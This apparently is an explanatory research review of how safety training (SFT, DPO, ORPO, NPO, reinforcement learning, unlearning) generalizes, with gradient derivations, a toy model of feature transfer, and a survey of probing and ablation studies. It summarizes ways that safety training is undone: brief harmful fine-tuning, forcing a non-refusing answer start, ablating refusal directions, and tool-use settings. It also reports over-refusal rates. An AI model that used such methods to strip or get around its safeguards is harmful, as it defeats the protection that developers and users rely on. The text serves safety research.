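# Does penalizing harmful answers suppress a general notion of harm or only surface patterns?

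## What do the two explanations claim, and what does each predict?

Safety training teaches a language model not to help with harmful requests, but its examples can cover only some of the requests users send. Trained models often stay safe on requests unlike any in the training data, yet they also fail on requests that a person would see as minor variations of ones they refuse. One explanation is that penalizing harmful answers acts on a general internal notion of harmfulness, so a few examples affect many kinds of harm. The other is that it suppresses only the wording, formats and openings that the training examples have in common. Most experiments on this question use open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). Applying their findings to frontier commercial systems is mostly extrapolation.

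### From a pretrained model to one that refuses

Developers start with a pretrained model, which they train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It responds to a prompt by producing one likely token after another, and nothing in its training objective discourages harmful text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two pretrained open models with 7 billion parameters each. They measured the harmful-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. This is the share of answers that give the harmful content a prompt asks for or invites. It was 69 percent for Llama 2 and 85 percent for Gemma, compared with 0 and 2 percent for their safety-trained versions.

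Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on example answers written by people or other models. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and training makes those refusals more likely. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes SFT as pure imitation learning. A refusal learned this way, with no signal about harmful completions, is an imitated refusal.

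In preference optimization, developers supply a preferred answer and a rejected one for each request, and training shifts probability towards the preferred answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) are two such methods. In safety training, the preferred answer is usually a refusal and the rejected one is harmful.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A detailed answer with helpfulness 0.8 and safety 0.5 would get a reward of 0.4, while a polite refusal that offers useful alternatives, with helpfulness 0.6 and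 safety 1, would get 0.6. A severe violation gets a reward of 0, however helpful the answer is.

Developers can also use unlearning, which here means training directly against harmful text, often alongside example refusals. Preference pairs, unlearning and reinforcement learning can all impose a penalty, which is a training signal that lowers the probability of a given completion.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a refusal lowers the probability of other answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to one. But SFT never shows the model the harmful answer, and it doesn't specify which answers lose probability. A penalty targets the harmful answer directly.

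Reinforcement learning can penalize only text that the model actually writes. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to begin with a refusal will almost never go on to produce harmful text, so there is almost nothing to penalize. SFT has a similar gap because people do not naturally write examples that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. After either kind of training, a model that is made to start its answer without refusing can therefore be almost as likely as before to continue with harmful text.

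### What each explanation claims

Suppose developers penalize instructions for stealing a car. Each training request asks, in English, how to steal one, and each rejected answer explains how. The developers then test the model on:

- the same request in different words;
- the same request in another language;
- a request for help with fraud;
- a harmless question with similar words, such as "How do I stop thieves from stealing my car?";
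- a task in which the model has tools (software functions it can call to act on the world) and a user directs it to unlock somebody else's car.

Any effect of training on prompts, harms, languages or settings absent from the training data is held-out transfer.

Concept-level suppression is the claim that the penalty works through an internal representation of harmfulness shared by many prompts and answers. Here, an internal representation means a direction in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If the activations for harmful and harmless examples differ consistently along one line, that line is a harmfulness direction. Researchers can measure where a text falls on it or push the activations along it.

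For the claim to hold in the car example, the model needs a representation that responds to both car theft and fraud. Training then has to strengthen that representation's link to refusals or weaken its link to harmful text, and the other requests have to activate it strongly enough for the change to affect the model's answers. Finding the representation is the easier part. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified a harmfulness direction in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but a model can have such a direction even if its safety training didn't use it.

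According to the surface-level explanation, the penalty works through wording, format or openings that the training examples happen to share. In the car example, these include the words "steal" and "car", the English language, and the phrases that begin the answers. Training adopts any cue that lowers the error, including a superficial one that separates good examples from bad. Qi and colleagues showed how simple such a shortcut can be. When they started a pretrained Gemma model's answers with a refusal phrase, its harmful-answer rate fell from 85 percent to between 1 and 14 percent without any safety training. The grammar of a request can also be a cue. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models learn to associate sentence templates with subject areas, sometimes strongly enough to override what a prompt means.

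In support of broad transfer, *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearning harmful answers to 100 questions also protected models on harmful questions they had not seen. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reports that DPO on English toxic text reduced toxicity in 17 languages. In support of the surface-pattern explanation, Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning only changes how likely a model is to use abilities it already has, and so fits the patterns seen in training.

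The two explanations are partly compatible. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread partly to the way harmful answers cluster in activation space, which fits the concept-level view, and partly to phrases and steps that harmful answers share, which fits the surface-pattern view. Shida and colleagues tested only one 20-billion-parameter model on 70 prompts. How shallow the suppression is also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

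### Three questions that often run together

Training a model to imitate refusals teaches it how to respond to a kind of request, while a penalty acts on a kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues favour acting on the answer because people can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, while the answers to all those versions look much alike. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of acting on the request with OpenAI's o3, a model trained with refusals. Two prompts asked it for identical technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, and it answered the neutrally worded one in full but refused the blunter one. Under the policy they propose instead, a question about the methods car thieves use may get a broad overview but no operational detail. Because the request is the same in both cases, only a signal about the answer can separate the overview from the operational detail.

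Whether training targets answers or requests does not determine whether it suppresses a general concept of harm or only surface patterns. A penalty on car-theft instructions may suppress only the phrase that usually opens them, and a model that learns to refuse by imitation may rely on a general sense of what makes a request harmful.

How widely the effect spreads is a separate empirical question, and the answer varies with the task. Li and colleagues found wide transfer across languages for toxic text, but they note that earlier work found little such transfer for refusing malicious instructions. Refusals learned by imitation can also spread. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot, with one training run per model, that fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and used no penalty. The share of harmful requests on which the model called its tool then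 fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo 12B. So transfer to a new setting does not by itself show that a penalty has affected a concept of harm.

Most evidence suggests that training makes harmful answers unlikely without removing the ability to give them. Qi and colleagues raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5 to 87.9 percent with a brief fine-tuning attack, far too quickly for the model to have learned the material afresh. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) went further than ordinary safety training by deleting the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, at most 0.001 percent of the total. Harmful answers dropped sharply and the models could still recognize and explain harm, but further fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the lost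 behaviour. "Unlearning" is usually measured, as by Zhang and colleagues, by how improbable a harmful answer has become, which doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to give one.

If an ability survives safety training, this is weak evidence about how the training suppresses its use. Shida and colleagues infer that "safety training will not generalize far" from the premise that "reinforcement learning redistributes probabilities", but this does not follow. Training could use a general representation of harm to shift probability away from every harmful answer while leaving the knowledge itself untouched. A little fine-tuning could then reverse the shift, even though the original suppression was based on a general concept of harm.

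### Wide transfer without a concept of harm

A third possibility is that the penalty suppresses a form that many harmful answers share. Instructions for stealing a car and instructions for committing fraud both tend to start with an agreeable opening and continue in numbered steps. If the penalty suppresses that form, the effect will spread from theft to fraud, and to most other requests for instructions, even though the model's response does not depend on harm as such. Suppression of a shared form is much easier to mistake for suppression of a general notion of harm than narrow surface-level suppression, which affects only cues peculiar to the training examples.

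Zhang and colleagues found evidence that this happens at least in part. After unlearning, stock openings such as "Here's a plan" became very improbable in answers to harmful questions, and so did individual steps that recur across crimes, such as obtaining false identity papers. But on a harmless question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the word "Here" fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. A crude version of the shared-form account, in which the model just becomes less likely to write lists, cannot explain this difference. The model must be distinguishing harmful questions somehow. It might use a representation of harm, or it might rely on cues in the request, combined with the harmless examples that Zhang and colleagues mixed into the training data to preserve ordinary behaviour.

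The requests on which Zhang and colleagues' method failed included persuasive articles and other open-ended writing, which have no fixed set of steps to suppress. The paper attributes this to harmful knowledge that is too dispersed to unlearn, but a shared-form account would predict the same failures. Li and colleagues' toxicity results fit the shared-form account less well, because they come from short continuations of toxic passages, which have neither an agreeable opening nor numbered steps.

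Blanket caution can also produce apparent transfer. A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more harmful requests in new wordings, languages and domains, and only testing it on harmless requests can show that caution is the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 4 percent of them before safety training, 30 percent after one unlearning method, and 5 percent after another that protected about as well on unseen harmful questions. Some of the first method's transfer may therefore be plain caution, but caution explains little of the second's.

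### What each possibility predicts

The table applies the two explanations to the car example. The entries for harmful requests describe how the harmful-answer rate changes after training. The last row covers ablation, which means removing a direction, neuron or weight to see what the model can no longer do.

| Test | Concept-level suppression | Surface-level suppression | Shared-form suppression | Blanket caution |
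|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, reworded | Falls | Falls only where the training words or openings recur | Falls | Falls |
| Same request in another language | Falls, if one representation serves both languages | Little change | Falls in part: numbered steps survive translation, English openings do not | Falls |
| Request about fraud | Falls | Little change | Falls if the answer would be a list of steps; little change if it would be, say, a persuasive letter | Falls |
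| Harmless question with similar words | Model still answers | Over-refusal rises | Model mostly answers, perhaps less readily in list form | Over-refusal rises |
| Same harm during tool use | Fewer harmful actions, harmless ones continue | Little change | Little change: a tool call has no opening phrase or list | Fewer tool calls of every kind |
| Ablating a harmfulness direction | Harmful answers return on all the tests | Little change | Little change | Little change |

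Rewording harmful requests is the most common test, but also the weakest. Even a penalty that suppresses only surface patterns can pass it, because a reworded request for car-theft instructions still calls for nearly the same answer, with the same opening. Requests about fraud are a better test, provided that some of them call for answers other than instructions.

Tool use tests whether refusal extends beyond written answers, since a tool call shares so little form with them, but a failure can be explained in more than one way. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters matched versions of the same requests, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call in the matched version. That looks like a refusal confined to its training format. Yet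 *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found, in eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, that harmfulness remains easy to read from the activations when tools are present, but the models need a much stronger harm signal before they refuse. On that evidence, the concept of harm carries over to the new setting, but its link to refusal weakens. Neither explanation in its pure form predicts this mixed outcome, which could fit more than one column of the table.

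Ablation comes closest to testing the mechanism, but its result depends on removing the right direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. They took harmless instructions, such as one asking how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "no" to agreement, while pushing along the refusal direction still produced a "no". Ablating the refusal direction by mistake could bring back harmful answers under any of the accounts in the table, because all of them can end in a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, so removing the one for theft might leave the response to fraud in place even if both belong to a broader concept.

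Ablation also does not always have the effect the theory predicts. Gupta and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests and removed it. Refusals fell in Command R 7B, fell less in Mistral and Llama models, and rose in Qwen and Gemma models.

Researchers usually find the direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the two sets may differ in style as well as in harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes, simple classifiers trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them, often detected malicious prompts by their phrasing and trigger words. A direction extracted from the same kind of comparison could carry those cues too. Unless the harmless prompts match the harmful ones in wording and form, ablating the direction might then restore harmful answers even if the penalty suppressed only surface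 patterns, a result listed in the table only for a concept of harm.

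## How does a penalty on one answer change the probability of others?

A penalty on car-theft instructions changes the model's weights, which also produce its answers about fraud, cooking and everything else. How much the penalty affects other answers depends on how hard training pushes on each answer and how much the weights behind different answers overlap. The push comes from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which differs between methods.

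In the formulas below, x is a prompt, r a refusal and h a harmful completion. The probability that the model answers x with y is p(y | x), and p₀(y | x) is the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Each is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient ∇log p(y | x) gives the rate at which log p(y | x) changes as each weight increases. A training step subtracts η times the gradient of the loss from the weights, where the learning rate η is small.

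### Training on refusals alone

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals has the simplest loss:

L(SFT) = −log p(r | x)

Each step of SFT on refusals adds η∇log p(r | x) to the weights. The harmful completion does not appear in the formula, so although the other answers must lose probability in total, any particular one can gain. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports such a gain in a model with 350 million parameters, fine-tuned on only the preferred answers in a dataset of human preferences. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones and sometimes exceeded it. Both kinds of answer are conversational replies, which the model was learning to write. The data was general dialogue, so the result shows what can happen after SFT on refusals, but not how often it does.

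### Penalizing the harmful completion alone

The simplest penalty, called gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction loss for a harmful completion h to a prompt x, giving L = log p(h | x). Each step subtracts η∇log p(h | x) from the parameters, and the penalty does not weaken as the completion becomes less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this causes what they call catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 7B forget invented biographies, its general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish.

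Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as the answer becomes rarer:

L(NPO) = (2/β) log(1 + (p(h | x) / p₀(h | x))^β)

The gradient of the NPO loss is W∇log p(h | x), with W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), where p is the model's current probability of the harmful completion h and p₀ is its probability before training. At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1. W shrinks as p falls, and it shrinks sooner when the positive number β is larger. If training makes h a hundred times less probable, W drops to 0.02 with β = 1, but only to 0.77 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier whose training examples have little in common, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

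Safe Unlearning, the method with which Zhang and colleagues protected models on unseen harmful questions, adds two more terms to this penalty:

L(Safe Unlearning) = −α log σ(−β log(p(h | x) / p₀(h | x))) − γ log p(r | x) − log p(a | q)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a is a helpful answer to a harmless question q. α and γ set the balance between the terms. Apart from a constant factor, the α term is the NPO loss. The other terms are ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and on harmless answers. Without the refusal term, the models answered harmful questions with repetitive nonsense. Without the harmless-answer term, Llama 3.1 8B's score for conversation quality fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

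The weight W depends on the probability of the whole answer, so a purely superficial change can lower it. With β = 1, making the first word of a harmful completion a hundred times less probable cuts W to 0.02, even if every later word stays as likely as before. In Safe Unlearning, the effect was not limited to the first words. In a harmful answer that was not in the training data, the probability of the word "criminal", well past the opening, fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004.

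### What DPO pushes on, and when it stops

DPO compares the refusal with the harmful completion. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a shortcut for reinforcement learning on human preferences, one that needs no separate scoring model. The quantity that matters is the gap m, which measures how much more the refusal has gained since the start of training than the harmful completion has:

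m = log(p(r | x) / p₀(r | x)) − log(p(h | x) / p₀(h | x))

L(DPO) = −log σ(βm)

The gradient takes two steps to derive. The slope of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and here z = βm. The reference probabilities never change, so the gradient of m is ∇log p(r | x) − ∇log p(h | x). Multiplying the pieces gives:

∇L(DPO) = −β σ(−βm) (∇log p(r | x) − ∇log p(h | x))

A training step therefore raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful completion, and the same weight, σ(−βm), scales both changes. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when βm reaches 2 and to 0.007 when βm reaches 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight, for much the same reason as under gradient ascent.

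The weight depends only on the gap, which can widen because the refusal becomes more likely or because the harmful completion becomes less likely. Suppose that β = 1, the refusal starts with a probability of 0.005, and the harmful completion starts with 0.2. If the refusal climbs to 0.74 while the harmful completion stays at 0.2, m reaches 5 and training nearly stops, even though the model would still give the harmful answer one time in five. In practice, the refusal would take some of its new probability from the harmful completion, but the loss doesn't require this.

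A model that already gives this refusal with probability 0.9 can raise its log-probability by only about 0.1, so it must widen the gap almost entirely by lowering the probability of the harmful completion. But real refusals are longer, and even a model that always refuses gives any exact wording a low probability, so it can widen the gap by learning the developers' preferred phrasing.

A small β keeps the weight high until the gap is very wide. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.007 at a gap of 50 rather than 5. This is why Zhang and colleagues count DPO as an unlearning method only at some settings, such as a small β, and why their two versions of DPO gave such different protection.

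*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses these limits for refusals. It treats an answer as a single token, whose probability depends on its logit, the raw score the model gives each possible token before turning the scores into probabilities. Once the refusal's logit has risen by C more than the harmful answer's, the DPO weight is below roughly e^(−βC). The refusal's probability then stops rising, although it may still be far from 1.

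Their other criticism concerns answers outside the pair. In the DPO gradient, the terms for all other answers cancel out, leaving only the logits of r and h. The gradient therefore does not directly act on a third answer, and the weight update may even make that answer more likely.

As a remedy, Zhao, Cai and colleagues combine the NPO penalty with SFT on refusals, including refusals that follow a harmful start to an answer. The push on the refusal then never fades. As the harmful completion becomes less likely, an extra term grows and slightly lowers the logits of all answers. They tested the combination on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

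They claim in their introduction that DPO suppresses harmful answers more than it reinforces refusals, which seems to point the other way. The gradient alone does not determine which effect is larger, because the same weight multiplies both the push down on the harmful answer and the push up on the refusal. Either effect can be larger, depending on how much the refusal's probability can still rise. DPO does not guarantee a low probability for the harmful completion or a high one for the refusal.

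### ORPO's constant refusal term

ORPO uses no reference model and combines SFT with a penalty in one loss. Hong and colleagues define P(y | x) as the average probability per token, whose logarithm is log p(y | x) divided by the number of tokens. The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P).

L(ORPO) = −log P(r | x) − λ log σ(log(odds(r) / odds(h)))

The number λ sets the strength of the comparison, and Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. The comparison term has the gradient:

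−λδ (∇log P(r | x) / (1 − P(r | x)) − ∇log P(h | x) / (1 − P(h | x))), with δ = 1 / (1 + odds(r)/odds(h))

In ORPO, δ depends on the current odds, not on how far they have moved since training began, so the penalty is weak from the start if the model already prefers the refusal. For example, if λ = 0.1, the refusal has P = 0.8 and the harmful completion has P = 0.5, then the odds are 4 and 1, and δ is 0.2. The push on the harmful completion is 0.04, while the push on the refusal, including the SFT part, is 1.1, so in this case ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the refusal.

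The factor 1/(1 − P) grows as P rises, although the *ORPO* paper at one point describes it as largest when P is low. For a given δ, the penalty is therefore stronger on harmful completions that the model is likely to write than on unlikely ones.

### Reinforcement learning can penalize only what the model writes

DPO, ORPO and NPO train on stored harmful completions, which can come from any source. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. Reinforcement learning usually works on-policy, meaning it trains only on the model's own latest answers. For an answer y with reward R, a basic policy-gradient step adds ηR∇log p(y | x) to the weights. A reward of −1 for a harmful completion h gives the same step as gradient ascent, but only when the model writes h. Averaged over many samples, the size of the step is therefore proportional to p(h | x).

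Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, has the model write G answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes the scoring: each answer gets an advantage A, its reward after normalization within the group. Without the corrections for answer length and for changes in the model since it wrote the answers, the loss is:

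L(GRPO) = −(1/G) Σ A(i) log p(y(i) | x), summed over the answers i = 1 to G

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) isolates the penalty, which is the part of this gradient that comes from answers with a negative advantage. The penalty lowers the probability of any answer that scores below its group's average, even if the answer's reward is positive.

A model that usually refuses harmful requests is rarely penalized for a harmful answer. If it answers harmfully 1 percent of the time and writes five answers per prompt, only about one group in 20 contains a harmful answer. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about one group in 200 does. In the other groups, the model may learn to phrase refusals better, but it learns nothing about which harmful answers to avoid.

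*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) supports this indirectly. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO to train 11 safety-trained chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to win the approval of simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. In a simulated therapy setting, the larger chat models learned little harmful encouragement, while two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters learned a great deal. They conclude that safety training acts as a filter, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces.

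Their rewards encouraged harm and did not punish it, so extending the finding to penalties is an inference, though the same filter should apply.

The filter does not always keep rare answers out of training. One chat model with 4 billion parameters showed no harmful encouragement at the start of therapy training but ended up with more than the smaller models. Eshuijs and colleagues contrast GRPO with an earlier set-up that collected 160 answers per round and trained only on the 10 best and the 10 worst, so even a rare answer could enter training. To penalize rare harmful completions, developers could sample as widely or use prompts on which the model still fails. It is unknown whether the filter is as strong in frontier models.

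### The first-order rule for transfer

All these penalties come down to subtracting some multiple of ∇log p(h | x) from the weights. What that does to another answer y′ to another prompt x′ follows from a standard approximation. For a small change in the weights, log p(y′ | x′) changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with that change. The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Penalizing answer y to prompt x therefore gives:

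change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ −η ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′)

For NPO and DPO, the weight of the step multiplies the right-hand side. If the two gradients point in similar directions, penalizing y also makes y′ less likely. If they are at right angles, the probability of y′ doesn't change, and if they point in opposite directions, y′ becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, built a general account of fine-tuning on this influence between examples. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives the same approximation and shows that the influence is symmetric, meaning that a step on y changes y′ about as much as an equal step on y′ would change y. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies over-refusal, applies the approximation to the first token of the answer, where it is easiest to compute.

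For the weights of a model's last layer, and an answer of one token, the dot product splits into two factors:

∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′) = (a · a′) × (u · u′)

The vectors a and a′ are the two prompts' activations just before the last layer. The vector u has one entry per possible token. The entry for the token y is 1 minus y's probability, and the entry for any other token is minus that token's probability. The vector u′ has the same form for y′. The factor a · a′ is large when the model represents the two prompts similarly, so how far the penalty spreads depends on which internal features the prompts share. Earlier layers add further terms.

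Even on a single prompt, the factor u · u′ can cause a penalty on one harmful answer to make another more likely. Suppose the model has three ways to begin its answer: harmful opening A with probability 0.6, harmful opening B with 0.3, and a refusal with 0.1. For A and B, u · u′ is −0.44, and for A and the refusal it is −0.24. Penalizing A therefore makes both of the others more likely, and B gains more than the refusal. DPO with the refusal preferred over A does better. In the same units, and leaving out the weight in front, the refusal's log-probability rises by 1.5, but B's still rises by 0.5. The change in B is proportional to the probability of A minus that of the refusal, so B starts to fall only once the refusal is more probable than A. This is an example of the third-answer problem that Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe. For a penalty on A to lower B's probability directly, A and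 B must share something in earlier layers that the refusal lacks.

The same rule explains why DPO can reduce the probability of the answer it is meant to promote. Training on the refusal raises its probability, while the penalty on the harmful completion lowers it in proportion to how similar the two answers' gradients are. If the gradients are similar enough, the refusal becomes less likely overall. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches this conclusion for preferred and rejected answers that resemble each other. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to penalties that grow fastest along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024)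 shows that adding an SFT term for the preferred answer counteracts the fall, and both Safe Unlearning and ORPO contain such a term. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead reduces the penalty on individual tokens of the rejected answer when it estimates that penalizing them would interfere with the preferred behaviour.

A language model uses the same weights for all answers, so penalizing one answer can change the probability of others. The one-step analysis of DPO in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ignores shared features, so it predicts no update for an answer that never appears in the training data. That would hold if each answer had its own parameters. The concept-level and surface-level accounts of suppression are both claims about what the answers share.

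### A toy model of shared features

A small linear model shows how concept and wording compete. It scores the tendency towards a harmful answer as a weighted sum of features. Every harmful prompt activates a shared concept feature, "this is harmful", at strength 1. Every prompt also activates its own wording feature at strength 2, so wording is more prominent than the concept. Training takes one penalty step of equal size on each of N prompts.

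Because the score is a weighted sum, its gradient with respect to the weights is the list of feature strengths. Each step therefore lowers the concept weight by 1 and that prompt's wording weight by 2. After N prompts, the concept weight has fallen by N and each wording weight by 2. The score on a training prompt falls by N × 1 through the concept and 2 × 2 through the wording, for a total of N + 4. A reworded prompt activates the same concept feature but a wording feature that training never changed, so its score falls by N. Transfer is the fall on the reworded prompt divided by the fall on the training prompt, which is N/(N + 4).

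| Training prompts | Fall on a training prompt | Fall on a reworded prompt | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 104 | 100 | 0.96 |

With one prompt, the penalty acts mostly through the wording weight. With 100, it acts almost entirely through the concept weight, because every prompt lowers that weight while only one prompt lowers each wording weight. This happens even though each prompt activates its wording feature twice as strongly as the concept feature. If the concept feature's strength is 0.5 instead of 1, the same transfer takes more prompts. Transfer from N prompts is then N/(N + 16), so 16 prompts give 0.5 and 100 give 0.86.

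Any feature that all the training prompts share, such as being in English or containing the words "how to", builds up in the same way as the concept. A feature present in only half of them builds up half as fast, so varied training data favours the concept over incidental cues. The same applies to features of the answers, including any superficial difference that consistently separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

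Now add a feature for answer form, such as an agreeable opening followed by numbered steps, which every training example activates at strength 1. Its weight falls by N, exactly like the concept's. After 100 training prompts, the scores have fallen as follows:

| Case | Through the concept | Through the form | Through its own wording | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 100 | 100 | 4 | 204 |
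| New harmful request for numbered steps | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| New harmful request for a persuasive letter | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless request for numbered steps | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the model had no concept feature, the answer to a new harmful request for numbered steps would still fall by 100 units, compared with 104 on a training prompt. Transfer would be 0.96, the same as with the concept alone. Testing on harmful requests for instructions therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and only the bottom two rows can. If training also includes enough harmless numbered lists, they push the form weight back up without changing the concept weight, so the remaining transfer comes from the concept. This may partly explain why Safe Unlearning barely changed the probability of a harmless list's opening while making the same opening very improbable in harmful answers.

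### What the toy model leaves out

Every step in the toy model has the same size, but the weights in real penalties such as NPO and DPO shrink as the harmful completion becomes less likely. Shrinking all the steps equally limits how far the score falls in total but doesn't change the transfer ratio. If training stops once the score on the training prompts has fallen by 10 units, the score on a reworded prompt falls by 2 units after training on a single prompt and by 9.6 after training on 100.

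Real models are also nonlinear, and the harmful-answer rate is a nonlinear function of the scores. Suppose the harmful answer starts 8 units ahead of the refusal, whose score stays fixed. After training on six prompts, the harmful answer's score has fallen by 10 on those prompts and by 6 on reworded ones, so the model refuses the training prompts but still answers the reworded ones. After training on ten, it refuses both. The rate therefore shows no transfer at six prompts and complete transfer at ten, although the harmful answer's score on reworded prompts falls smoothly throughout. A model can also combine features, for example by responding to numbered steps only when the request is harmful, which a weighted sum of separate features cannot represent.

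Finally, the features in the toy model never change, while training a real network can alter them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the gradient similarity between two inputs stays fairly stable while a network learns to recognize handwritten digits. Ren and Sutherland also checked a looser version of the fixed-features assumption for language models, and found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly constant. If that holds in safety training, where a penalty spreads depends largely on the features the model had beforehand. In a model with a strong general feature for harm, a few examples would then be enough to spread the penalty to harmful answers in general. In a model without one, the penalty would spread through whatever else the training examples have in common.

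## Do models represent harmfulness in general, or only the words that go with it?

A penalty can suppress a general notion of harm only if the model represents one. Researchers look for this representation in the model's activations, where a simple classifier can usually separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. But in the standard datasets, the two kinds of prompt also differ in vocabulary, phrasing and punctuation, so the classifier may be responding to any of these.

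### How researchers look for a concept

Researchers usually start with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They run each prompt through the model and record the activation at one layer, either at a single token or combined over all the prompt's tokens. This gives one vector a for each prompt, with thousands of entries in a model of 7 billion parameters.

A linear probe computes a score from that vector:

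s(a) = w · a + b

The probe labels a prompt harmful if its score is above zero. Researchers train the weights w and the number b so that the labels are correct on the training prompts, then test the probe on new ones. Because the probe only adds up weighted activations, it can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in a simple form.

The difference-in-means method finds a direction by subtraction:

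d = (mean activation of harmful prompts) − (mean activation of harmless prompts)

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1), and two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means, d, is then (3, 0). An activation's harmfulness score is its dot product with d, so the harmful prompts score 9 and 15 and the harmless ones score 3 each. The second entry doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

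AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well scores separate the groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 9 and 5 and two harmless ones score 6 and 2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

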